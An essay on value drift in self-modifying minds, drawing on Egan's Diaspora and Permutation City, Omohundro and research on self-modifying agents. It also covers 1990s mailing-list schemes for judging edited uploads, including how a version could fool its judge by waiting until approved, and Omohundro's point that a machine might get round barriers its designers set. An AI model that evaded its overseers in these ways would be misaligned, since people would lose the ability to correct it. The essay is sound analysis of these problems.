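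Williams, Sandberg, Parfit and Yudkowsky would judge the carpenter differently, but all of them have grounds to side with Kate about the final plan. If Peer creates people who have none of his memories or aims, he does not live on in the way Williams required, the pattern Sandberg describes stops, hardly any of the connections Parfit describes hold, and on Yudkowsky's view no shred of him is left. They would find Durham much harder to judge, because he may have changed a single mood or most of his mind. Parfit would tell Maria that once she knows exactly what Durham kept, she needn't ask whether he is really Durham. She wanted someone who remembers the old world and cares what happens to her, and she can find out whether he does by talking to him.

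## Communities with chosen values in Diaspora

When Peer rewrites himself in *Permutation City*, the change affects hardly anyone but Kate. *Diaspora* is about whole societies of minds that can choose what to value. The novel opens in 2975, about nine hundred years after software minds began to live together. They think up to eight hundred times faster than flesh-and-blood people, so by their own reckoning they have had more than 700,000 years to make those choices.

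### Three branches of humanity

In *Diaspora*, humanity has split into three groups, which Yee's (2000) review of the novel calls strands. Fleshers have biological bodies. Gleisners are software minds in humanoid robots, and most live in the asteroid belt. They think at the same speed as fleshers and, as Kirkus Reviews noted, insist on dealing with the physical universe in real time. Citizens, by far the largest group, live as software in communities called polises, each with its own hardware. Some citizens began as humans who uploaded, many during the Introdus, a mass migration in the late twenty-first century. Others have never had a body.

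The branches mostly leave one another alone. Gleisners consider the citizens remote and self-absorbed, while citizens think the gleisners' plans to spread among the stars are childish. Yet they aren't indifferent to the fleshers, the people they left behind. In the opening chapter, published separately as *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), the gleisners use a laser to push an asteroid off a path that might hit the Earth in three hundred thousand years. The fleshers have the most to gain from this, since the citizens have backups all over the solar system.

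Fleshers have divided further. "Statics" keep the bodies and brains that evolution gave them, while "exuberants" have altered their genes. Some exuberants have only adapted to a new diet or to life in the sea. Others have changed how they think, and can handle ideas in genetics or meteorology as easily as a static thinks about a rock. In a speech quoted in the newsletter Sharpen Your Axe, a flesher named Liana says, "We're losing each other." She explains that some groups can now barely understand each other, even with software to help, because they divide the world into different categories and end up "caring about wildly different things".

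Liana describes both a loss of understanding and a divergence of values. The two are hard to tell apart from inside a community, because people who can't talk to a neighbouring community can't find out whether its members want anything different.

The dream apes are an extreme case. Their ancestors removed their own capacity for language, so later generations have no words with which to question that choice. They can no longer modify themselves either, and Liana doubts that they understand where they came from.

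Liana belongs to the bridgers, whose founders moved from Turin to Atlanta three centuries earlier to deal with this problem. In each generation, they alter every child's brain slightly and in a different direction, so the population spreads evenly across the whole range of a trait instead of gathering at its ends. Each bridger can talk easily to a circle of fairly similar people, and these circles overlap. Two bridgers may barely understand each other, but they can always communicate through a chain of at most four intermediaries.

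A bridger chain resembles the overlapping links by which Parfit connected the stages of one life. But each link in the chain is a living person who can answer questions, whereas Peer's earlier selves are gone and can't explain Hawthorne to him. The chain lets the people at its two ends understand each other, perhaps perfectly, but they may still want incompatible things.

### How Konishi makes a citizen

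Konishi polis, two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra, grows its children from "mind seeds". Its founders translated the first seeds from human DNA. Each seed has a billion fields, and each field holds one of sixty-four instruction codes. An unconscious program called the conceptory runs this growth and maps what it has learned about the three kinds of field.

- **Infrastructure fields** have only one code that is known to produce a working mind, so the conceptory never varies them. They build the mental architecture that all citizens share.
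- **Trait fields** have several codes with known effects. Some produce opposite extremes of temperament or taste, and others make differences too small to notice.
- **Indeterminate fields** have one code that works and sixty-three that nobody has tried.

Most children have between one and twenty parents, and take after them partly by design and partly by luck. Every few decades the conceptory also creates an orphan, so that the polis can discover which new kinds of mind are possible. It chooses the orphan's traits at random from the safe options, and does the same with a thousand indeterminate fields. It can't work out the result beforehand, because the only reliable way to predict what an altered seed will do is to run it, which creates the mind.

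Egan follows one orphan from seed to citizen.

1. The seed makes copies of itself throughout a block of memory called the womb. Copies in different places run different instructions, much as cells in an embryo turn into different organs.
2. Meaningless pulses run through the half-built networks. Other instructions keep the connections where pulses arrive together and dismantle the rest.
3. The developing mind begins to request data. An inborn bias leads it to the polis library, where it learns to look for a balance of repetition and novelty.
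4. Another inborn drive makes it seek a response. The library ignores its chatter, so it wanders until it finds three citizens named Inoshiro, Blanca and Gabriel, who tease it and teach it games.
5. It learns to predict these friends by modelling what they believe, including what they believe about it. From this it builds a model of its own mind.
6. At the 5,023rd inspection, the mind meets the polis's definition of self-awareness, and the orphan becomes a citizen named Yatima.

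The conceptory can end the process at the first sign of damage until the last step, after which it has no power over Yatima. The womb becomes Yatima's exoself, which no other software in the polis may touch. (Most citizens have no gender, and Egan uses the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis" for them.) Yatima now has what Egan calls "an inalienable right to madness and suffering", so if ve goes mad, nobody can treat ver without consent, even if ve is too ill to give it.

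The founders therefore fixed little that could be called values. Every new mind is curious and wants an answer when it speaks, but these are drives rather than values. The infrastructure fields stay the same because no other code is known to work, whether or not anyone thinks the result is good. Temperament and taste vary by design. Yatima picks up nearly everything else from the library and from vis friends. Ve takes vis name from a recording in which someone comforts an orphaned lion cub, and later adopts that person's appearance. Konishi passes on its values much as human families do, by raising a child who already has some inherited drives.

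The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has repeatedly recommended the novel, would probably approve of this restraint. In The Latecomer's *Weird Truths*, he compared the makers of artificial intelligence to parents and argued that nobody should want every generation to inherit the same values, partly because the parents' values might be wrong.

But the conceptory tests only for sanity, and a sane child could still be cruel. Konishi can take that chance because there is so little scope for cruelty there. The philosopher Toby Ord told Henderson, in *The best books on Big History*, that citizens cannot suffer bodily harm unless they will it, so violent crime is "against the laws of physics". A society of fleshers that left its children's values so open would run a greater risk.

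### Outlooks

Citizens can change their own values with an outlook, a program that runs in the exoself and keeps adjusting the mind to maintain a chosen set of attitudes. Egan writes that each outlook offered "a slightly different package of values and aesthetics", often built from pleasures that citizens had inherited from their human ancestors (quoted in Ellis 2014, a student essay in *Recovered Writing*). An outlook can alter anything from a taste in pictures to a moral principle, or hold it steady. During a later interstellar voyage, some citizens who stay awake for the whole journey use outlooks to remain sane and joyful.

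Inoshiro, a proud delinquent, introduces Yatima to outlooks at an art show in another polis. Yatima hesitates, then runs the one the artist intends visitors to use. In *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a 2022 interview with Warburton, Schwitzgebel said that the clouds suddenly stand out to Yatima as they never would have before. Yatima feels altered and says, "I'm still myself. I think," and Inoshiro answers, "Pity."

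This use of an outlook is harmless because Yatima knows what the outlook will do, runs it for a short time and can judge it afterwards with vis ordinary tastes. A time limit didn't protect Carver in "Axiomatic", but the memory of a taste for clouds is much less dangerous than the memory of a conviction that nobody matters.

### Inoshiro's choice

As a young citizen, Inoshiro finds the danger to the fleshers funny. While the gleisners are moving the asteroid, ve says with gleaming eyes that one slip of the laser will make the fleshers "die in pain", then reassures Yatima that the citizens would be all right. Later the two friends borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and visit Atlanta, where they meet Liana and her partner, Orlando.

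Twenty-one years after that visit, an astronomer on the Moon discovers that two neutron stars are about to collide and will hit the Earth with gamma rays within four days. Inoshiro and Yatima go back to warn the fleshers and offer them a place in the polises. A static diplomat spreads fears that the pair have come to trick or force people into uploading, and many refuse to listen. The burst wrecks the atmosphere. Over the next few years most of the survivors suffocate, starve or die of poisoning, while citizens and gleisners search for anyone they can still upload. Liana dies, but Yatima and Inoshiro save Orlando.

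Inoshiro then installs an old outlook, alone and without telling Yatima. It is a sealed set of beliefs about the nature of the self and "the futility of striving", taken from a creed that once spread among fleshers. Anyone who runs it also gives up the kinds of reasoning that could expose its faults. Egan calls it "universally self-affirming", meaning that its users will always approve of it and can't be talked out of it.

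Yatima finds Inoshiro calm and no longer interested in the physical world. Ve fails to persuade Inoshiro to move with ver to another polis and concludes, "What you are now is not Inoshiro." Yet ve accepts that nobody else has the right to question Inoshiro's choice, let alone the power to reverse it. The same rule has protected Yatima's own mind since ve became self-aware.

Inoshiro's contentment isn't evidence that the outlook is good, because the outlook would have made anyone content. Nick's loyalty in *Quarantine* was equally permanent, but argument could still redirect it. In Inoshiro's case, nothing that happens later and nothing a friend might say could lead ver to see the choice as a mistake.

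Ellis calls the change a kind of suicide. He grants that Inoshiro chose it freely, but argues that ve has lost freedom of the will and so is less than a full person in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's theory supports the claim about free will but not the one about personhood. Frankfurt held that even the willing addict lacks a free will, since his craving would move him to act whether or not he wanted it to, and the same is true of Inoshiro's new attitudes. But Frankfurt's test for being a person is having volitions about one's own desires, and Inoshiro can pass it because ve wants to be someone who no longer strives.

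Ellis also judges Inoshiro by Nietzsche's ideal of constantly overcoming oneself, and faults ver for ruling out further change. Carver does better by that standard, because Ellis thinks Carver's permanent indifference to human life leaves room for more transformation. Ellis adds that Carver is still responsible for his killing. But a standard by which a murderer's self-transformation is better than Inoshiro's retreat needs to be corrected by some other value.

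Inoshiro's choice is defensible because ve was in great pain, harmed nobody and used a method that vis society permits. Schwitzgebel, speaking to Warburton, noted the outlook's resemblance to Buddhism. He expected most readers to see the choice as a disappointing mistake, but added that "maybe there's something to that". Nobody says that people who reach similar beliefs through years of meditation have died.

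People who enter a monastery can change their minds, though, and someone who leaves after ten years may have good reasons. Yatima's judgment is persuasive because Inoshiro gave up this ability when ve didn't need to. An outlook that switched itself off after a decade would have relieved the same pain and then let Inoshiro decide, in a calmer state, whether to run it again. Grief was also an accurate response to the fleshers' deaths, which were a real loss. The Inoshiro who went back to Atlanta would presumably have wanted to go on caring about them, at least once the worst was over.

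Whether Inoshiro has died is less clear. Parfit judges survival by psychological links such as memories, habits, interests and intentions. Inoshiro probably keeps many memories and may keep some habits, but vis interests and intentions have gone. Yatima can miss the friend who dragged ver to art shows without deciding how many of these links a person needs to survive.

### Polises that turn inward

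Inoshiro isn't the only citizen who responds to the disaster this way. According to LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump*, many in Konishi reprogram themselves to value only pleasure and private pursuits. Yatima is dismayed and leaves for Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to understanding the physical universe. The polis later sends a thousand copies of itself towards the stars to find out why the collision came seven million years earlier than physicists had predicted.

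Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims and its attitude to the outside world. Konishi's citizens prefer mathematics and philosophy, and regard even simulated touch as a violation of autonomy. In Carter-Zimmerman, simulated bodies that people can touch are normal. A citizen who comes to disagree with their polis's charter can move to a polis with a different one.

Whether the two polises show value drift depends on the starting point. Both have changed a great deal compared with twenty-first-century humans, but Konishi has changed little compared with its own traditions, because a mathematician who ignores the ruined Earth lives much as Konishi's mathematicians did before. The clearest drift is in citizens who cared about the fleshers and then edited the concern away.

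Carter-Zimmerman and the inward polises disagree partly about facts. Citizens who care only about private pleasure still depend on hardware in the physical universe, and their pleasure would end if that hardware were destroyed. The polises survived the first burst because their hardware could withstand radiation, but the travellers later find a message warning of a much greater danger, from which the only escape is to leave the universe. Carter-Zimmerman is right that the physical universe matters, even by the standards of the inward polises.

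Once everyone is safe, the facts don't show whether a thousand years are better spent on theorems or on stars. Warburton suggested to Schwitzgebel that the novel might endorse value pluralism, the view that there are many real goods and no common scale for ranking them, and Schwitzgebel agreed that this was part of it. The polises put pluralism into practice fairly well, competing for members without conquering each other.

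However, free movement can also narrow the range of values within each polis. Yatima was among the Konishi citizens who cared most about the outside world, so vis departure makes Konishi more inward-looking without altering anyone's mind. If enough people like Yatima leave, each polis will hold only people who already agree with its charter, and its children will grow up among them. Hanson expected copying to have a similar effect on uploads. The bridgers of Atlanta worked to prevent this kind of sorting among fleshers, but the polises have no equivalent group.

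Carter-Zimmerman's citizens cross interstellar space out of loyalty to the physical universe, but the first complex minds they find there live in a virtual one. In the ocean of a planet they name Orpheus, the citizens discover living sheets, each a single molecule weighing twenty-five thousand tonnes. The patterns in these sheets carry out a computation, and creatures live inside it with no knowledge of the ocean around them.

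### The existentialists' question

Schwitzgebel considers the freedom to choose values the novel's central subject. He told Warburton that it poses "the existentialists' question in its purest form", and when recommending the book elsewhere he put that question as "what can and should we want?" He takes existentialism to hold that people are free to work out what they value and then pursue it. Ordinary life greatly limits that freedom. Warburton, then fifty-nine, observed that he could decide to become the world's best violinist but would find that very hard to achieve. A citizen has no job to keep and no ageing body, faces almost no scarcity, and can install both a love of the violin and the skill to play it.

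Citizens come closer than people do to choosing their values from nothing, but perhaps not as close as possible. Yatima is curious long before ve can choose anything. Ve is free to remove vis curiosity, but ve would need a reason based on something else ve values. Mark, in "Reasons to Be Cheerful", comes closer, but even he needs a few values to start from.

In *The best books on Philosophical Wonder*, an earlier interview with Warburton from 2020, Schwitzgebel described how this freedom could go wrong. A citizen who chose too narrow an interest might keep editing verself to like it more, until ve was "ecstatically counting blades of grass". He contrasted this with a citizen who makes herself love mathematics above everything, but adjusts her settings when a friend suggests that she has gone in rather deep. She then looks back in surprise at how absorbed she had been. The friend could help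 because the edit had left the mathematician willing to listen, but Kate was unable to help Peer in this way.

Schwitzgebel thought the novel's world mixed, "but closer to utopia", and its citizens give him good grounds for this. They have had hundreds of thousands of subjective years to become monstrous, but they still flirt, quarrel and go to art shows. Yatima and Inoshiro go to warn the fleshers even though they have nothing to gain from it. Hermann, a citizen who uploaded in the twenty-first century, has remade his personality so often that he calls himself his own great-great-grandchild, and he is still good company. In his interview with Henderson, Ord named keeping a coherent sense of self over such a long life as one of the new problems in the book, and Hermann seems to have solved it by treating it as a joke.

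The fleshers' fate is the best evidence for a bleaker view, that communities can all be humane and still drift too far apart to help each other in an emergency. The citizens meant well and told the truth, and millions of people died after refusing to believe them. Liana had feared that the branches would stop understanding each other, but the man who did most of the damage was a static, with the same kind of brain as everyone alive today. His listeners understood the warning but didn't trust the people who brought it, who had lived apart from them for centuries and wanted them to give up their bodies.

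The novel gives stronger support to the claim that chosen values can be humane than to the claim that they can be stable. Konishi protects each citizen's right to choose values but does nothing to keep those values from changing. Citizens who want stability have to provide it themselves, either through friends who will argue with them or by running an outlook. Inoshiro ran an outlook, which kept vis values perfectly stable.

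### Yatima and Paolo

The last chapters are about Yatima and Paolo, the son Orlando created after becoming a citizen. They have followed an older species, the Transmuters, through so many universes that they have only each other for company. When the trail ends, each must decide what to do next.

At the end of Diaspora, Paolo decides to die. As Schwitzgebel summarizes it, Paolo has played through all the possibilities he sees in his own personality and has pretty much done everything. A reader on Worlds Without End found the ending unexpectedly moving and hoped that death might one day feel "rather as completion". Paolo has finished something he cared about, so his choice doesn't come from the boredom that Williams described.

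Paolo could instantly avoid the problem by installing an outlook that gave him new things to want, but he would rather die as the person who wanted the old ones. Peer, with his random vocations, would find this absurd. Paolo's choice suggests that he agrees with Yatima about Inoshiro, and thinks that a contented stranger with his memories would barely count as a continuation of himself.

Yatima chooses to go on alone with mathematics. Ve had this interest as a young citizen in Konishi, kept it through the disaster and the voyage, and is returning to it after trying a great deal else. Peer at his lathe may look similar from outside, but a timer assigned him his interest. Among other problems, Yatima intends to study what has stayed the same in ver since the orphan in the womb first began to think.

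## The argument that a mind able to edit its drives will drift

Peer and Inoshiro might find little in themselves that had never changed if they looked for it, as Yatima does at the end of *Diaspora*. Peer changed through a long series of edits and Inoshiro through a single one, and both approved of what they did. These cases illustrate a general argument that a reader can assess without accepting anything else in the novels.

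### Four premises and a conclusion

1. The mind can edit its own drives.
2. It will have reasons to do so, such as boredom, pain or curiosity.
3. It judges each edit by the values it holds at the time.
4. Some edits change those values, so a slightly different judge decides on the next edit.
5. A chain of edits, each of which the mind approved, can therefore end with values that the original mind would have refused.

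The argument works because someone can approve of each change in turn and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start. A strict vegetarian decides that mussels are acceptable because they have no brains. After a year of eating mussels she sees little harm in prawns, and after another year she sees little harm in fish. Ten years later she orders a steak, which would have appalled her when she first ordered mussels.

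The argument shows only that drift can happen. Showing that it will happen requires two more assumptions: that the mind keeps editing itself for a long time, and that its later edits don't undo the earlier ones. The argument also covers only changes that a mind makes to itself. The noocytes imposed changes on others, and the competition among copied uploads that Hanson describes could change what a population values even if no upload edited itself.

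### A worked example

Suppose we list how strongly a mind cares about each of a very large number of things. The list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per thing. We can measure how similar two minds' values are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the minds care about the same things in the same proportions, 0 if their concerns have nothing in common, and −1 if each wants the exact opposite of what the other wants.

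Suppose that each edit leaves the mind's values 0.99 similar to the previous ones, and that each change is at right angles to everything the mind has cared about so far. At every step, the mind compares the new values with its current ones and finds them almost identical. But each edit multiplies the similarity to the original values by 0.99, so after *n* edits it is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to half after 69 edits, to about 0.37 after 100 and to about 0.05 after 300.

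If the mind instead compares the result of each proposed edit with its original values and refuses any edit that would bring the similarity below 0.90, it stops after ten edits. The tenth brings the similarity down to 0.904, and the eleventh would bring it to 0.895. With smaller edits, both outcomes just take longer to reach. If each edit leaves the values 0.999 similar to the previous ones, a mind that checks against the original stops after 105 edits, while one that checks only against the previous step still falls to 0.37 similarity with the original after a thousand.

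The result depends heavily on the edits being fresh. If each edit undoes the one before, the similarity never falls below 0.99, however many edits there are. If they all push the same way, the angles add up, and the similarity is close to zero after 11 edits and close to −1 after 22. Edits in random directions give the same figures as fresh ones on average, though a single mind might drift much less or much more. Predicting whether a mind will drift therefore requires knowing what steers its edits as well as how large they are.

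An edit that leaves a similarity of 0.99 is also a bigger change than it sounds. The arrow's new component has length √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14, so each edit adds an interest roughly a seventh as strong as all the mind's existing concerns put together. If a woman developed an interest in sailing that strong, she and her family would notice the change.

The example also treats all values alike, so losing a taste for opera can count as much as losing an objection to murder. It also lets every value change. If Peer's love for Kate made up half of the original arrow (measured by squared length) and he never let it change, edits in new directions could not bring the similarity below 0.5. The similarity could fall further only if some of his other values turned into their opposites. The example also assumes the mind always wants another edit. Inoshiro's outlook removed that wish, so vis values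 changed enormously once and then stopped changing.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, tells the same story with a pill. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist, and could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. The person then keeps repeating the offer. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, because he is sure he would keep to his ideals at 95 per cent of his old reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent, and he thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If each later Gandhi tolerates a further loss of five points, he eventually becomes a killer.

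The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit before he takes any pills, because after five he would be only 95 per cent Gandhi and would want to set it at 90. He could swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Parfit's Russian nobleman relied on his wife in much the same way. Such a limit is called a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a conspicuous but arbitrary point.

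### Why a mind might refuse

The first premise is the hardest to dispute in the long run. As Hanson allowed, people may one day understand uploads well enough to edit them. Designers might try to deny a mind access to its own workings, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro doubted that this could succeed with a capable machine. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he argued that a system with a reason to change itself would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers made it feel sick at the thought of altering its own code, it might build another system to do the altered computing.

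Omohundro's main argument challenges the second premise. He agreed that intelligent systems would want to improve themselves, for example by running faster, but thought they would take great care to keep their goals, because keeping almost any goal is part of achieving it. If a machine that loves books let someone give it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it now loves, which by its present standards is one of the worst changes it could make.

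In Yudkowsky's simpler example, Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. As *preference stability* explains, he refuses because he expects that his future self would then commit murders, which he now regards as bad. He only has to care about other people and understand what the pill does to refuse it, even if he has no special attachment to his own personality.

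Gandhi's refusal relies on the third premise of the drift argument, that a mind judges an edit by the values it holds at the time. This premise leads to drift if the mind considers only whether it can live with the next step, but to stability if it also considers what its changed self will do and which further edits that self will accept. A Gandhi who looked that far ahead would refuse the first 1 per cent pill unless he had his fence ready.

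Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied the question mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and scores each possible future by its present goals. An agent that scores each future by the goals it will have by then does best to give itself goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. Most people are a mixture of the two. A composer may want a symphony to exist and also want the feeling of having written one, and only the second wish is easier to satisfy by editing the mind than by years of work.

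In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens to agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality. Some agents had a slightly wrong goal, picture of the world or rate of discounting the future. Their losses did not grow over time, because an agent with a nearly correct goal still protects that goal. But if an agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, its losses grow exponentially in the worst case.

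This happens because the agent discounts the future. Let γ be the weight it gives each step relative to the step before, and let ε be the largest loss, in present value, that it may accept by mistake. Damage that begins at step *t* counts only γᵗ⁻¹ as much today, so the eventual loss can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Suppose that γ is 0.95, that ε is 0.01, and that the most the agent could gain from any point onwards is 20. The possible loss is about 0.13 after 50 steps and 1.7 after 100, and after about 150 it reaches the full 20.

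Tětek and colleagues describe this as a worst case that not every such agent will reach, but they expect many realistic models to show the same exponential pattern in the long run. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. Even so, the result shows that a mind can care about its goals, look ahead and make only small mistakes, and still have no guarantee of keeping those goals. A mind that discounts the future less has some protection, because its loss grows more slowly.

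Omohundro himself allowed some exceptions, the most interesting of which he credited to Carl Shulman. A peaceful mind surrounded by aggressors might give itself a real desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and then show them the change. If the aggressors believed this, they would leave the mind alone. The edit would serve the mind's original aims, and a perfectly clear-sighted mind could approve of it, but its new desire for revenge would then influence how it judged every later edit.

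### Minds without clear goals

The usual reply to Omohundro is that humans have no such clear goals to preserve. Gandhi, in the example, has one relevant value and knows exactly what the pill does, but real people have many half-formed and conflicting concerns and often can't tell which of them a change would affect. *Preference stability* similarly concedes that less advanced agents might want an improvement that kept their preferences intact but be unable to find one.

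Omohundro expected a machine to deal with this by working out exactly what its goals were before it changed anything. For a human mind, working out the goals may already change them. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will drive in circles forever. The driver can stop by dropping one of the three preferences, but the preferences don't determine which one. Making a whole human mind consistent in this way would require thousands of such choices, and two careful people could start with the same mind and end with quite different ones.

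People also seek out experiences that they know will change their values, such as travelling, studying and having children, and hardly anyone sees these changes as a threat. Yet most parents would refuse any amount of money to take a drug that stopped them loving their children. This suggests that people protect some of their values and are likely to refuse a large, clearly labelled edit. They are much less likely to notice a small one whose effects they can't predict.

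*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes a more radical objection, that a rational agent doesn't need to preserve its goals at all. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the wish overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up no longer wanting to paint the wall. On this view, she never neglected a goal that she had, because she worked towards it for as long as she had it.

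A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that her decision will prevent it. The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue. The paper's argument works better for desires that people want to satisfy only while they have them. In another example from the discussion, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever anyone offers it. She gives up that goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. If she simply liked cake, it is hard to see what she has lost.

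Most drives are like Ronya's desire for cake. A bored man wants his boredom to end and doesn't mind whether a good book or an edit ends it. Most values are like the wish for a blue wall. Gandhi wants there to be peace even if he later stops wanting it. A mind therefore has good reason to guard its values, but often no reason to guard its boredom, fear or appetite.

Editing drives is the easiest way for a mind to drift despite Omohundro's argument that it will protect its values, because drives help determine what a mind comes to value. Peer, for example, had no boredom left to make him question his work on table legs. A mind could carefully protect all its values, edit only its drives, and find after a century that it had spent its time very differently and come to care about different things as a result.

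### A pleasure machine and the missing aliens

Members of the Extropians' mailing list discussed this danger in the autumn of 1998. Den Otter had imagined a machine worn on the head that gave instant, safe pleasure, and thought it would sell extremely well. In October another member, John Clark, replied that such inventions might solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found any sign of aliens. Clark worried about creatures that could change their emotions, personalities and goals whenever they liked. "Once you change yourself you may not want to change back," he wrote, even if you had begun to behave bizarrely or suicidally.

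Clark thought that difficult ambitions would be the first to go. Someone who kept failing could switch to an easier goal, or skip the goal and feel proud of having done nothing. Anyone who thought this a stupid idea could edit that opinion too. He compared the process to a positive feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone howls because it is too close to its loudspeaker. He said that all complex mechanisms cope badly with such loops, and he expected the same of people, aliens and computers the size of Jupiter.

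Clark's creatures resemble those agents in Everitt and colleagues' paper that judge the future by the goals they will have by then. Clark gave no reason why everyone should judge this way. A mind can also stop a loop of self-editing with limits set in advance, as Mark does in "Reasons to Be Cheerful".

Two years earlier, in an exchange about switching off emotions, Michael Butler had suggested that a "Vulcan mode" switch would be more prudent than an irrevocable change. Clark's warning shows the weakness of this idea, because once the switch is on, a person without emotions decides whether to turn it off.

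Hanson replied to Clark on 2 November. He had been studying what he called the great filter, the combined obstacles that keep dead matter from becoming a civilisation that others can see. He estimated that these obstacles reduce the chances by a factor of more than 10²⁰, and he found it hard to believe that Clark's machine could account for even a factor of ten. It would have to destroy the civilisation on nine planets out of ten, and do so thoroughly enough that nothing as advanced appeared on the same planet for at least a billion years.

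This is a strong objection to Clark's theory about aliens, but it barely weakens the warning to individuals. Hanson said he could easily imagine that large fractions of a population would succumb. The people who refused the machine could still build things and have children, so a civilisation could survive even if most of those who tried it were lost to it.

### Stored copies as judges

Doug Bailey proposed a safeguard for his own mind. He would keep two backups of its latest acceptable version. One would go into an archive, where he and others could study which changes had worked. An artificial intelligence that he called the gatekeeper would hold the other, which would act as a judge. Every 24 hours the gatekeeper would wake the judge to examine the current Bailey. If the judge approved, the new version would replace the backup, but if it found the new version suicidal, psychotic or "just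 plain 'weird'", the backup would be restored. Cautious people could hold these reviews more often, and bolder ones perhaps once a month.

The scheme answers Clark because the mind that has changed no longer decides whether to change back. It assumes that the judge can understand its successor well enough to assess it, and that the successor can't escape. Another member, Scott Badger, asked whether a version that expected rejection would make a secure copy of itself. Bailey replied that new versions would have only provisional rights and could not set up gatekeepers of their own. He also recognised that replacing a rejected version raised awkward questions about its rights, and was willing to let it live on separately.

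On 3 November Bailey found a more serious flaw. A new version that wanted a drastic change, but expected the judge to object, could wait until it had been approved. The judge would see nothing wrong, and the version would become the new standard and could make the change with nobody left to stop it. "I've been fooled by myself!" he wrote. His solution was to have the original Bailey judge every later version.

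Bailey's two schemes correspond to the two rules in the worked example. If the daily judge accepts anything 0.99 similar to itself, and the mind makes one edit a day in a new direction, its similarity to the original will fall to 0.37 after a hundred days without any deception or any objection from a judge. If the original is the judge instead, and insists on a similarity of 0.90 to itself, it stops the process on the eleventh day.

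But Bailey saw that the original might not understand what was good about a later version, and might therefore permanently limit his development. The original may also have worse values. If a slave-owner had stored a copy of himself a year before he became an abolitionist, the copy would have had the power to change him back.

Hal Finney raised two further problems with the daily judge. A person might drift into an uptight, restricted outlook that only a mind-expanding experience could cure, and the judge would reject that experience. Finney worried more about a gradual trap, such as a cult that draws someone in a little at a time. After a few weeks the judge would be a believer too, and would help keep the person in.

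In a message of 9 November, Hanson objected that the scheme treated people as if they lived alone. It takes more than a day to find out whether you like a new version of yourself. But if you wait a month, your friends, colleagues and customers will have been dealing with the new version, and won't want to start again with someone who remembers none of it. Two friends might also change together in ways they both enjoy, and then find that only one of their old versions approves. Hanson thought such reviews had a place, but that nobody could undergo them often, and that they became more disruptive the longer one waited. The objection applies most strongly to Bailey's improved scheme, because the original might reject a version that had spent ten years building a life.

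Finney replied the same day that a daily check would still protect people against adopting a new worldview overnight. He compared such changes to religious conversions and powerful drug experiences, which may benefit people who would often have refused them the day before. He said the check in effect commits its user to gradual change. That gives friends time to notice and argue, which Inoshiro's sudden edit did not, but it does not prevent drift through a long series of small steps.

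### Yudkowsky's three copies

A year later, on 28 November 1999, Yudkowsky described what he would do as an upload. He would try to understand and improve himself, which he thought would keep him busy until his mind grew senile. He would then suspend himself and wake a backup, which would read his notes and try again.

He would prefer to have three copies. Two would take turns modifying each other, with the one being modified always suspended, so both would gain improvements and experience in making them. The third would stay a "baseline normal" and supervise. No copy would have to modify its own mind while thinking with it, and the supervisor, unlike Bailey's judge, would always be awake.

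The plan assumes that an unmodified human can supervise two minds that are growing steadily more capable. The human would notice if one of them became violent or incoherent, but might not notice a subtle change in what it wanted, and might not be able to stop it. Yudkowsky conceded that any of the three would probably have the chance to "seize power". He said den Otter's plan for a group of uploads would need something more complicated and more prone to error, and asked him how he would keep everyone's upgrades perfectly synchronised.

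The three copies would also share the same blind spots. If Yudkowsky had a flaw that made a harmful edit look attractive, all three would have it at the start, and the supervisor would approve the edit for the same reason as the others. A friend with different values might be a better supervisor, but would also be more likely to block a change that Yudkowsky would have welcomed.

### What happens to patients

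Drugs for Parkinson's disease offer some evidence on the fourth premise, because they sometimes change what patients want. The disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, help patients move, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

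Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, assessed 470 patients in Luxembourg. They found signs of such a disorder in 15.4 per cent of the 253 taking agonists and 6.9 per cent of the 217 not taking them. Among 156 patients they followed for two years, these signs became more common in those taking the drugs. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but age at diagnosis made only a minor difference, and sex and other medicines made none.

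A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, compared 613 patients with 179 people who did not have Parkinson's. Impulse control disorders affected 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the others. The risk increased with the dose of dopamine agonist, which makes it more likely that the drugs are responsible.

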